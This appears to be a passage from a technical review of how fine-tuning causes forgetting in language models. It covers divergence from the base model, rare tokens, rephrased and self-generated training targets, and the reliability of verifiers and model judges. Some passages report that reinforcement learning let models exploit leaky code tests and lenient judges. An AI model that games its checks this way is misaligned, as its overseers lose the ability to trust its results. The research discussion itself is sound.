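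The digit task, like language tasks, has many correct behaviours. One set of SFT labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. In reinforcement learning, the network could settle on any correct labels. The methods reached different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but the amount of forgetting was about the same at equal divergence from the base model, so a single curve of forgetting against divergence explains 96% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.96$). The lower figure of 71% for language models comes from a three-billion-weight Qwen model trained on mathematics, science and tool use.

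They then tested whether the choice of labels alone could reduce forgetting. For each picture, they took the network's own probabilities for the correct digits, rescaled them to add up to 1, and sampled the training labels from the result, which is the distribution $q$ derived above. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this toy task, then, forgetting depended on the distribution of the targets rather than on the training algorithm. Computing $q$ is easy with ten possible labels but infeasible for a language model, which has far too many possible answers.

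Other measures were worse predictors of forgetting in the toy task. The size of the change in the weights accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how it was measured, and the change in the network's internal activations accounted for 52% to 55%.

#### The direction of the divergence

The law in *RL's Razor* uses the base model as $P$, but the bound of $-\log a$ has the base as $Q$. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of a correct answer from $a$ to $b$. In either direction, the closest distribution multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives its distance with the base as $P$:

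$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{tuned}) = a \log \frac{a}{b} + (1-a) \log \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Changing the relative probabilities among the correct answers, or among the wrong ones, adds to this distance. The two directions therefore give the same best distribution but different distances to it. The minimum distances below are for a question that the base model answers correctly half the time.

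| Accuracy after fine-tuning | KL(tuned ‖ base) | KL(base ‖ tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 100% | 0.69 | infinite |

With the base as $P$, the divergence is infinite if the tuned model gives zero probability to any answer the base model could give, so one can't use the curve from *RL's Razor* to predict forgetting from $-\log a$. The mismatch probably matters little for the general argument, because in the toy task the divergence with the base as $Q$ still accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting.

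#### Why the link is not a law of nature

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a shift on the new task should damage old abilities. The available proof covers only the shift on the old tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if an old task's score runs from 0 to 1, it can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence over whole answers to that task's questions. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 0.1, and above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. A developer who fine-tunes on one task usually has no complete list of the old tasks, and so cannot measure $D$ on all of them.

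*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a more abstract case, a model whose outputs are a mixture of old behaviour, with weight $\beta$, and new behaviour, with weight $1-\beta$. If the two don't overlap and all the training data shows the new behaviour, the SFT loss contains the term $-\log(1-\beta)$, which is smallest at $\beta = 0$. Training then removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model represented it perfectly. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data shows the old behaviour, the best value is $\beta = \lambda$ instead. The model's own answers supply such data, but only for questions from the new task. The analogy is therefore a reason to expect the model to keep its usual way of answering those questions, but it is little evidence about other abilities.

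The evidence is mixed. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models fine-tuned on GSM8K under many different settings scored lower on helpfulness and safety the further they had moved from their base. The correlation of 0.52 in *Retaining by Doing* comes mostly from the difference between reinforcement learning and the two kinds of SFT. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every comparison. The table compares the two kinds of SFT, with the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

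| Model and new task | Own answers: KL | Own answers: drop | 70B model's answers: KL | 70B model's answers: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction following | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
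| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 |

In four of the six rows, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. This is a serious objection because a developer considering S3FT is choosing between two kinds of SFT target, not between SFT and reinforcement learning. Some of the differences are small, and each divergence is estimated from 100 examples. The divergences also vary by a factor of several hundred between tasks, presumably in part because they are summed over answers of very different lengths, so a pooled correlation is hard to interpret.

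Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, divided the divergence by the number of tokens and still found no stable relation between divergence and forgetting. They trained two models on documents instead of answers. On synthetic news articles, the correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, down to −0.55. Each correlation comes from only a few runs, so the negative values may be noise.

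### Rare tokens

Another explanation concerns individual tokens. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. Xie and colleagues show that if the target token has probability $p$, a training step raises its logit in proportion to $1 - p$. This factor is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and almost 1 for a token with a probability of 0.1%. The less likely token also adds 6.9 nats to the loss, about 66 times as much as the more likely one. A few unlikely tokens can therefore account for much of the distance between a gold answer and the base model.

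When the model samples its own answers, rare tokens appear only as often as their probabilities imply, and the large updates they cause are cancelled by many small updates in the opposite direction. Gold answers can contain such tokens no matter how low a probability the model assigns them. If this explanation is right, training on its own answers changes the model less because they contain few rare tokens, and removing those tokens from gold answers should work as well.

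The token masking by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, tests this account. Since any masking reduces the amount of training, they repeated the experiment with a random quarter of the tokens masked, and again with the most probable quarter masked. The table gives the average relative change in scores on other tasks.

| Tokens left out of the loss | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −34.7% |
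| Least probable, about a quarter | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Random quarter | −8.6% | −40.4% |
| Most probable quarter | −7.9% | −33.0% |

The Llama results fit the account well, because only removing rare tokens helped. The Gemma results are less clear, because leaving out any quarter of the tokens prevented most of the forgetting. Rare tokens can therefore explain only part of the improvement. Still, leaving out only the 6% of tokens with a probability below 0.1% reduced Gemma's loss on other tasks from 38.2% to 2.9%.

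Some improbable tokens carry content rather than style. In gold solutions to MATH problems, numbers were among the improbable tokens much more often than in the models' own solutions. Even so, Gemma and Llama improved on MATH when training skipped the improbable tokens and got worse when it included them.

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B only on its own wrong answers to MBPP exercises. Its MBPP score fell from 59.3% to 56.1%, whereas training on its own correct answers raised it to 60.6%. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, the model trained on wrong answers scored 77.0%, compared with 72.6% for the base model and 18.5% after training on gold answers. The scoring required answers in a fixed format, so some of the drop to 18.5% may be a failure to follow the format. These results are roughly what we would expect from the first derivation. Filtering for correctness determined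 what the model learned about the new task, and training on its own text protected its other abilities, whether or not the text was correct.

The size of the weight change is a weaker explanation. Training Gemma on rephrasings changed its weights slightly more than training on gold answers, but scores on other tasks fell by 3.2%, compared with 38.2% for gold answers. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama on unmasked gold answers, they used standard techniques against overfitting to keep the weight change about the same as with masking. Scores on other tasks still fell by 11.2%, whereas they rose by 1.9% with masking. However, the harm from rare tokens depends on the training settings. At a much lower learning rate, unmasked gold answers caused little forgetting in the same model.

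## Rephrasing gold answers with the base model

A model that can't answer a question may still be able to rephrase a correct answer given in its prompt. Training on these rephrasings gives the model information it lacks, in wording closer to its own than the gold answer's. How much closer depends on the rephrasing prompt and on whether the text remains probable without the gold answer, since the model doesn't see that answer during training.

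### The prompts

Yang and colleagues used one template for most tasks in rewrite-SDFT. It contains the question under the heading "Instruction", the gold answer under "Reference Answer", and the request "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." The training template is similar but leaves out the reference answer.

For mathematics, the rephrasing template describes the model as an expert, includes an instruction to refer to the reference answer, and ends with "Great! Let's think step by step." GSM8K's gold solutions are terse, so this ending encourages the model to write out its working. The training template lacks the ending, so the two prompts differ in more than the gold answer.

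To test how much the prompt's wording matters, Yang and colleagues replaced "Using the reference answer as a guide" with "Refer to the reference answer". They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on OpenFunctions, a dataset of function calls, and on Dolly, a mixed collection of instructions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Targets | Function calls | Python (HumanEval) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
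| None (base model) | – | 19.6 | 13.4 | 29.4 |
| OpenFunctions | Gold answers | 34.8 | 9.8 | 21.5 |
| OpenFunctions | Rephrasings, "Refer" | 35.7 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| OpenFunctions | Rephrasings, "Using" | 36.6 | 15.2 | 29.1 |
| Dolly | Gold answers | 8.0 | 17.1 | 15.9 |
| Dolly | Rephrasings, "Refer" | 17.9 | 14.0 | 24.3 |
| Dolly | Rephrasings, "Using" | 16.1 | 14.6 | 26.3 |

The two wordings gave similar results, never more than about two points apart. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 1.8-point gap there is a difference of three problems. Both wordings did better than gold answers except on Python after training on Dolly. This is a narrow test of robustness because the two wordings mean almost the same thing. It doesn't show how much the results would change if the prompt prohibited copying or required a particular layout.

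Later prompts are more specific. Zhao and colleagues present the gold answer as a teacher's solution and tell the model to solve the problem in its own way without copying, using the solution only as guidance if it gets stuck. Wang and colleagues tell the model to keep every step correct, leave the final answer unchanged, and not mention that it is rewriting another solution.

### Good and bad rephrasings

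Suppose the question is "A baker makes 48 muffins and sells three quarters of them at 3 dollars each. How much money does the baker take in?"

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Gold answer | 48 × 3/4 = 36. 36 × 3 = 108. |
| Good rephrasing | Three quarters of 48 is 36, so the baker sells 36 muffins. At 3 dollars each, they bring in 36 × 3 = 108 dollars. |
| Mentions the reference | According to the reference answer, the baker sells 36 muffins. Multiplying by 3, as in the given solution, we get 108 dollars. |
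| Right result, faulty steps | The baker sells 48 ÷ 4 = 12 muffins. At 3 dollars each, they bring in 12 × 3 = 36 dollars. The answer is 108 dollars. |

Training on the third version would teach the model to cite a reference answer that no user has supplied. Training on the fourth would teach it to state a result that contradicts its own working. Both versions end in 108, so they pass a check of the final number.

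Yang and colleagues' example rephrasings have milder faults of the same kind. One GSM8K target opens with "Here is the response:", which suits the rephrasing prompt better than a word problem. Another target adds an explanation after a function call, although the answer was supposed to be a single string. A rephrased explanation of Python list slicing wrongly describes `a[-2]` as returning the last two elements, when it returns only the second to last, and `a[1:3:2]` as returning the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5, when it returns only the one at position 1.

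### Probable with the gold answer, improbable without it

Wang and colleagues raise the main technical objection to rephrasing. A text that is probable given the question $x$, the gold answer $y^*$ and the rewriting instructions $c$ may be improbable given $x$ alone, which is the prompt used in training.

The average training loss on rephrasings makes the problem clear. It splits into two parts:

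$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid x, y^*, c)\right] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y^*, c) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Both averages are over rephrasings $y$ that the model samples with the gold answer in its prompt. The first part is small if the model assigns high probability to the rephrasings as it samples them. The second part measures how much the gold answer and the instructions changed what the model would write, and it can be large even when the first is small.

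For example, a geometry solution might depend on drawing an extra line. The model might give the token that introduces this line a probability of 90% when the gold solution is in its prompt, but 0.1% when the prompt contains only the question. The token's negative log-probability is then 0.1 nats when the model writes the rephrasing and 6.9 nats when it trains on the rephrasing.

The training is meant to close some of this gap, because the model needs to learn to draw the line. The rest comes from incidental features that a better rephrasing could avoid, such as notation copied from the gold answer or an opening phrase that responds to the rewriting instructions.

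Measurements by Zhao and colleagues suggest the gap is often large. The table shows the average log-probability of the gold answers and their replacements, for questions the model solved alone and for questions it solved only when shown the gold answer.

| Model | Solved alone: gold answer | Solved alone: own answer | Solved with help: gold answer | Solved with help: rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
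| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −184 | −83 | −281 | −259 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −193 | −128 | −342 | −303 |

For Qwen, replacing a gold answer with the model's own answer brought the average 55% closer to zero, while rephrasing it brought the average only 8% closer. For Llama, the figures were 34% and 11%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to rephrasing, because the questions in the last two columns are harder and a rephrasing that spells out a terse solution has more tokens, which lowers the total.

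Requiring answers to be correct explains little of these low values. By the earlier derivation, if a model solves a question once in a million attempts, the closest always-correct distribution is only 13.8 nats from the base model. The rest of the −259 must come from length, ordinary variation in wording, and the avoidable mismatch, which these averages do not separate.

On MBPP, rephrasing brought perplexity most of the way down to that of the model's own answers. On MATH, a much wider gap remained. Using Llama 3 8B Instruct, Wu and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 2.45 for gold answers, 2.11 for rephrasings and 1.34 for the model's own answers. Perplexity also varied far more among the rephrasings than among the gold answers, with a variance of 9.28 compared with 0.81, so a few rephrasings were probably very unlikely under the model. Wu and colleagues take the high variance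 as a sign of hallucination. They had removed rephrasings with wrong final answers but had not checked the reasoning.

*MixSD* (2026) proposes much the same explanation of forgetting as the earlier account of rare tokens. If this explanation is right, a rephrasing reduces forgetting only to the extent that its tokens are likely given the question alone.

Wang and colleagues also object that a fixed prompt tends to produce uniform targets. If thousands of rephrasings share an opening and a layout, the training data covers only a few of the many ways the model might answer. The fine-tuned model may then repeat that format where it doesn't fit.

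### Training a rewriter

To address both problems, Wang and colleagues train a separate rewriter before they build the training set. The rewriter is the base model with a low-rank adapter, and they train only the adapter's weights. They use half of a set of 100,000 mathematics problems to train the rewriter and the other half for the later fine-tuning.

For each problem, the rewriter receives the question, the gold solution and a rewriting prompt, and writes ten candidate rewrites. A rule first compares each candidate's final answer with the gold answer. If they match, DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, judges whether the reasoning is valid. A candidate that fails either test gets a reward of zero.

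Those that pass then receive a likelihood score. The original base model computes the average negative log-probability per token, with only the question in its prompt:

$$\ell(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This measures the quantity that matters in the later fine-tuning, apart from the division by length. The score compares each candidate with the other accepted candidates for the same question. If their mean is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma$, it is approximately

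$$r_{\text{dist}}(y) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left((\ell(y) - \mu)/\sigma\right)}$$

A candidate with an average loss scores 0.5, and one whose loss is one standard deviation below average scores 0.73. Candidates are compared only with others for the same question, so a hard question does not lower the scores of all its candidates.

The last component rewards diversity. An embedding model turns each accepted candidate into a vector, and the distance between two vectors measures how much the candidates differ in meaning. A candidate's diversity score is the amount by which it raises the average distance within its group, or zero if it lowers that average. For example, if two of three candidates are identical and the third is at distance 0.2 from both, the average distance is 0.13. Without the third candidate the average would be zero, so the third scores 0.13, while the identical ones score zero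 because each lowers the average.

The total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} \left(1 + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\, r_{\text{div}}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the two $\lambda$ values set the weights of the other scores. GRPO then makes candidates with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

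After this training, the rewriter produces one rewrite for each problem in the other half of the data. The same check determines whether to use the rewrite or the gold solution, and ordinary SFT follows.

Multiplying by $r_{\text{task}}$ prevents the rewriter from earning a reward for probable but wrong text, since a model often assigns high probability to its own mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave failing candidates the likelihood and diversity scores too, the share of rewrites that passed fell from 75.0% to 71.6%, and the average mathematics score after fine-tuning fell from 21.12 to 19.52.

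In an appendix, Wang and colleagues show three solutions to the problem of finding the greatest three-digit base-8 number that is divisible by 7. The loss per token was 0.74 for the gold solution, 0.63 for a prompted rephrasing and 0.44 for the rewriter's version, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 48%, 53% and 64%. They attribute the improvement to a closer match with the model's preferred format and the removal of inessential text. But the rewriter's version is the longest of the three, and its first step only restates the problem, so part of its lower average loss may come from easily predicted filler.

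### What the rewards contribute

With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 66.3% of prompted rephrasings passed the check, compared with 75.0% of those from the trained rewriter. The rates were 53.4% and 60.2% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and 69.3% and 77.4% for Mistral 7B. Because fewer of the trained rewriter's rephrasings fail, the final training set contains fewer gold answers.

However, a higher pass rate does not explain the better retention. Wang and colleagues retrained the Llama 3B rewriter with parts of the reward removed. The general average in the table covers three collections of exam questions, excluding their mathematics sections. It was 45.21 for the base model and 37.26 after training on gold answers.

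| How the rewrites were produced | Pass rate | Mathematics average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter with all rewards | 74.96% | 21.12 | 43.17 |
| Rewriter without likelihood reward | 74.58% | 20.73 | 39.37 |
| Rewriter without diversity reward | 75.34% | 20.18 | 40.93 |
| Rewriter with pass-or-fail reward only | 78.25% | 20.07 | 39.23 |
| Fixed prompt, no trained rewriter | 66.33% | 19.84 | 40.32 |

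Removing the likelihood reward left the pass rate almost unchanged but increased the loss of general ability from 2.0 to 5.8 points relative to the base model. The rewriter trained with only the pass-or-fail reward had the highest pass rate, but its rewrites preserved general ability slightly less well than those from a fixed prompt. This is the best evidence for the objection to prompted rephrasing, because correct rewrites protected general ability much better when training had also made them probable given the question alone.

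The diversity reward also helped, though it is less clear how. It compares rewrites of the answer to a single question, whereas the criticism of fixed prompts is that they make rewrites uniform across the dataset. A rewriter could use the same headings in every solution and still earn the reward by varying the content under them. The final dataset also contains only one rewrite per question, which Wang and colleagues generate with greedy decoding.

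Raising the adapter's rank from 16 to the default of 64 increased average general ability from 40.26 to 43.17, but raising it further to 128 increased the average only to 43.19.

### Cost and reuse

Training the rewriter for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 38.2 GPU-hours. Writing the new dataset took another 1.5 and fine-tuning 5.8, for a total of 45.5. With prompted rephrasing, the total was 7.1 GPU-hours, less than a sixth as much.

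A developer who fine-tunes the same base model on several datasets can reuse one rewriter. Wang and colleagues applied the rewriter trained on mathematics to logic puzzles and medical exam questions. On logic, 68.3% of its rewrites passed, compared with 56.7% for prompted rephrasing and 70.2% for a rewriter trained on logic. On medicine, 70.5% passed, compared with 62.1% for prompted rephrasing and 71.0% for a rewriter trained on medicine. The rewriter's advantage over prompted rephrasing carried over to both new subjects, but the experiments do not show that it would carry over to another base model.

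A developer might get part of the benefit by using the likelihood score without training a rewriter. They could sample several prompted rephrasings, discard those that fail the check, and keep the one with the lowest loss per token given the question alone. Wang and colleagues leave selection among several candidates to future work, so the experiments don't show how much of the rewriter's advantage this method would recover. The method also couldn't produce text that the prompt never elicits, and it could favour repetitive answers.

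### Rephrasing only what the model cannot solve

*Mind the Gap* reduces the problem by rephrasing gold answers only for questions where the model produced no correct answer of its own. The mismatch then affects only about a quarter to a third of the targets, but it remains for the harder questions, where the targets rely most on information from the gold answer.

Zhao and colleagues deal with the remaining mismatch during training, using the probability-weighted loss mentioned earlier. This loss raises the logit of a target token with probability $p$ in proportion to $p(1 - p)$ instead of $1 - p$. The factor is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 50% but only about 0.001 for one with a probability of 0.1%, so very unlikely tokens have almost no effect at first. This limits the damage from odd wording, but it also slows the learning of a step that the model was very unlikely to produce,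 like the extra line in the geometry example.

### Revising the model's own wrong answer

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, show the model its own wrong answer next to the gold answer and tell it to revise it, correcting the errors while keeping what is valid. If the revision passes a check, it becomes the training target. They tested this on models that process images as well as text, using tasks that involved counting objects, reading analogue clocks, and working out the order of four shuffled pieces of a picture.

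The revisions were much closer to the model's usual output than the gold answers, which came from GPT-5.5. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the median perplexity was 5.33 for gold answers, 1.62 for revisions and 1.30 for the model's own wrong answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the medians were 5.90, 1.47 and 1.30. Wu and colleagues used different tasks, so these perplexities do not prove that revision works better than rephrasing.

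A poor correction can also have low perplexity. The prompt stated the right final answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can copy this answer and adjust the reasoning to fit it. They therefore repeated the revision step with the gold solution in the prompt but without explicitly stating the final answer. The table gives the share of revisions that passed.

| Model size | Clock reading | Picture order |
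|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 7B | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| 32B | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The smallest model usually repeated its first reading of the clock, so its earlier success seems to have depended on being able to copy the answer. This raises a real concern that its rephrasings may reach correct results through faulty steps. The 32B model could use the solution even when it couldn't copy the answer. A developer with a small model could run the same test before trusting its rephrasings.

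For models too weak to revise their own answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 correct only the errors in the models' failed attempts. This preserved some of the models' own wording. On clock reading and picture order, the edited answers had a median perplexity of 3.29 under the 3B model, compared with 8.16 for answers that GPT-5.5 wrote from scratch.

### Combining the rephrasing with the gold answer

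*RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds two stages after a prompted rephrasing. The first filters by meaning. An embedding model turns the rephrasing and the gold answer into vectors, and if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the gold answer becomes the target. In the second stage, a separate Qwen3 model receives the question, the gold answer and the accepted rephrasing, and merges the two answers into a single, more complete one.

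Several judge models then score how well the merged answer agrees with the gold answer, from 0 to 1. If the average score is at least 0.8, the merged answer becomes the target. Otherwise the merging model tries again, and after several rounds the highest-scoring attempt becomes the target. Training on these targets also includes a form of on-policy distillation, with the original model as teacher.

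Li and colleagues tested different similarity thresholds with SmolLM3-3B on questions about culture. Accuracy was 13.3% when every rephrasing passed, 19.7% at a threshold of 0.8, and 13.1% at a threshold of 1, which almost no rephrasing can reach. The scores at a threshold of 1 were the same as those for standard SFT, although the distillation should still have made a difference, so the runs may have differed in more than the threshold.

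They also trained on the merged answers with ordinary SFT, which separates the effect of the data from the effect of distillation. The table shows scores on MS-Bench, a test of general question answering. SmolLM3-3B scored 68.0 on it before fine-tuning.

| Subject of the training data | Gold answers | Rephrasings | Merged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and government | 66.5 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Science | 62.0 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
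| Culture | 55.0 | 53.0 | 58.5 |

Merged answers gave the best retention in all three subjects, and plain rephrasings gave the worst. Accuracy on the new subjects was 0.9 to 1.7 points higher with merged answers than with gold answers, but the spacing of the reported scores suggests that each gain amounts to about one more test question answered correctly.

These results are hard to explain by familiar wording alone. Another model writes the merged text, so it is no longer in the base model's own words, and Li and colleagues do not measure how probable it is under the model they train. The merged answers may have helped because they were clearer or more complete. *RAFT* therefore supports improving the content of the targets, but it is weak evidence that self-written targets help.

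## Checking that a target is equivalent to the gold answer

S3FT trains a model on its own answer or its rephrasing only if a judge finds the text equivalent to the gold answer. A text is equivalent if it answers the question as well as the gold answer does, whatever its wording. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) illustrates this with three answers to a question about the capital of France. "The capital of France is Paris." and "It's Paris." are equivalent, although they have little wording in common. "The capital of France is Madrid." differs from the first by one word and is wrong.

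The developer has to decide whether the check should cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is an error only if the check is supposed to cover reasoning. For training targets it usually should, because SFT trains the model on every token of the target, including the reasoning.

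The gold answer can also be wrong. According to the same survey, about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded mathematical reasoning, are wrong. When the gold answer is wrong, even a perfect judge of equivalence rejects the model's right answer, and the wrong gold answer becomes the target.

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets a wrong answer into the training set, and a false rejection keeps a right one out. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts.

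### Matching the final result

The GSM8K judge compares only the last numbers of the two answers, so it accepts faulty working like that in the muffin example. It also rejects some right answers, such as "The baker takes in 108 dollars by selling 36 muffins", where the last number is 36. To avoid such rejections, the prompt includes an instruction to end with the answer in a fixed phrase. When Gupta and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand, the judge was right on about 96% of them. With so few examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 87% and 99%.

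Harder mathematics needs more elaborate rules, because the answer may be a fraction, a set or a formula. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged only 86%. Recall was 78% on one of the harder datasets and below 60% on general science questions.

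Many of the rejected answers differ from the gold answer only trivially. *TinyV* (2025) lists a gold answer of "f(x) = 2 x" that doesn't match a model's "f(x)=2x", and two intervals that differ only in a plus sign before the infinity symbol. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote gold answers without changing their meaning. Four verifier set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these variants. In the default set-up of Math-Verify, a popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Often the only difference was a full stop after the answer, which a developer can strip before the comparison.

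Xin also found that one verifier accepted wrong answers when the gold answer was large. It tolerated a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the gold answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it could process when the gold answer was 10,000 or more.

Outside mathematics, rule-based verifiers reject far more correct answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested verifiers on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based verifier accepted 22.2% of them, while a model trained to verify answers accepted 78.7%. The rules did worst on lists and free text. With such a rule-based verifier, S3FT would discard most of the model's correct answers and then most of its good rephrasings, leaving a training set close to that of standard SFT.

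A hybrid check applies the rule first and then uses a model to check only the answers the rule rejects. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall by about three points while precision stayed above 98%. However, when a reasoning model with seven billion weights checked the rejected answers, its precision averaged 79%, so about a fifth of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### Running tests on code

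On MBPP, the prompts for both own answers and rephrasings include the three test cases that the judge runs. This avoids rejections over details that the task description leaves open, such as the function's name. But a program can pass these cases without solving the general task.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often this happens using MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per exercise to the original 3.1. Before any training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Some of these programs were fine, because the extra tests also have faults. Zhang then trained models by reinforcement learning with the original tests as the reward, and examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that earned a reward but failed the extra tests. About 48% were definitely wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as a faulty test, an input outside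 the task description or a time limit. If the same share of failing programs was wrong before training, about 7% of the programs that pass MBPP's own tests are wrong.

These errors were concentrated in the 77 training exercises where Zhang's check before training had found a weakness. On those, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other 173. A judge that is accurate on average can therefore be very unreliable on particular questions.

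Adding tests reduces false acceptances but can cause false rejections. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a problem where generated tests reduced the share of wrong programs accepted from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also reduced the share of correct programs accepted from 100% to 80.52%. On other problems, the new tests required correct programs to handle inputs that the specification excluded. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model had written to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. A developer should therefore run the gold program through every new test before using that test to check targets.

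### Asking a model that sees the gold answer

On NQ, Mistral judged its own answers, with the 86% accuracy reported earlier. Its input was the question, the candidate answer and the gold answer, and it had to reply "True" or "False". The input did not include the paragraph that the question was about, so Mistral could not check any detail that the candidate added to the gold answer.

A model that gives a wrong answer because of something it learned in pretraining may accept that answer for the same reason when judging it, so its writing and judging errors are probably correlated. Gupta and colleagues used the same judge to score the fine-tuned models, so any leniency in the judge would also raise the reported test scores.

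*Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a general bias of model judges towards marking answers as correct, which makes them better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. It also tests a method in which the judge first answers the question itself and then uses its answer as a reference. This helps when the judge can answer the question correctly, but when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence, it marks right answers as wrong.

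Putting the gold answer in the prompt doesn't fully solve this problem. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced true reference answers with false ones and asked 13 models whether a candidate answer agreed with the reference they were given. Each false reference was either a random name or term of the same type as the true answer, or a plausible wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent on open-domain questions from Natural Questions. The two columns for true references differ slightly because they use different sets of questions.

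| Judge | True reference | Random false reference | True reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6 | 64.2 | 96.3 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.9 | 69.8 | 91.6 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 98.7 | 91.5 | 98.7 | 96.6 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Accuracy dropped most when the candidate answer matched the false reference, and the judge rejected the candidate answer anyway. The drop almost disappeared when the false reference was the answer the judge would have given. Larger models were not consistently more reliable, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

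Gold answers are usually true, but they can still conflict with what the judge has learned. When the base model is also the judge, such conflicts are most likely at the rephrasing step, because the gold answers there are the ones the model's own answers failed to match. The judge may then reject a faithful rephrasing. This case is more like the plausible false references, where the drops were mostly small, but a judge from a different model family is still safer.

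Using several model judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine frontier models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. They also describe model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit such errors. S3FT's base model cannot, because its targets are generated before training, but a rewriter trained against a judge can.

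In the 2024 study of Selective Self-Rehearsal, the task was to answer questions from a document, or to decline when the document lacked the answer. Gupta and colleagues labelled 175 responses by hand to check two ways of detecting whether a response answered or declined. Rules that searched for phrases such as "I don't know" were right on 86.6% of the responses and missed many of the ways a model can decline. Mixtral-8x7B was right on 96%, but the audited prompt showed it only the response and asked whether it answered or declined. A fluent wrong answer would count as an answer, so the 96% is not evidence that Mixtral could tell right answers from wrong ones.

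### Two-way entailment

An option that takes less compute is a natural language inference model, a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two-way entailment counts two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) first combines the question with each answer into a full statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and then scores entailment in both directions. If the gold statement implies the candidate but the candidate does not imply the gold statement, the candidate leaves something out, so the check can separate incomplete answers from equivalent ones.

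The method rejects many correct answers when applied to them directly. Hoche and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, and the average similarity was only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Complete sentences compared with the bare gold name or term scored 0.27. The second case resembles S3FT on NQ, where the gold answers are short phrases and an instruction-tuned model tends to write sentences. Turning both answers into statements before comparing them should help.

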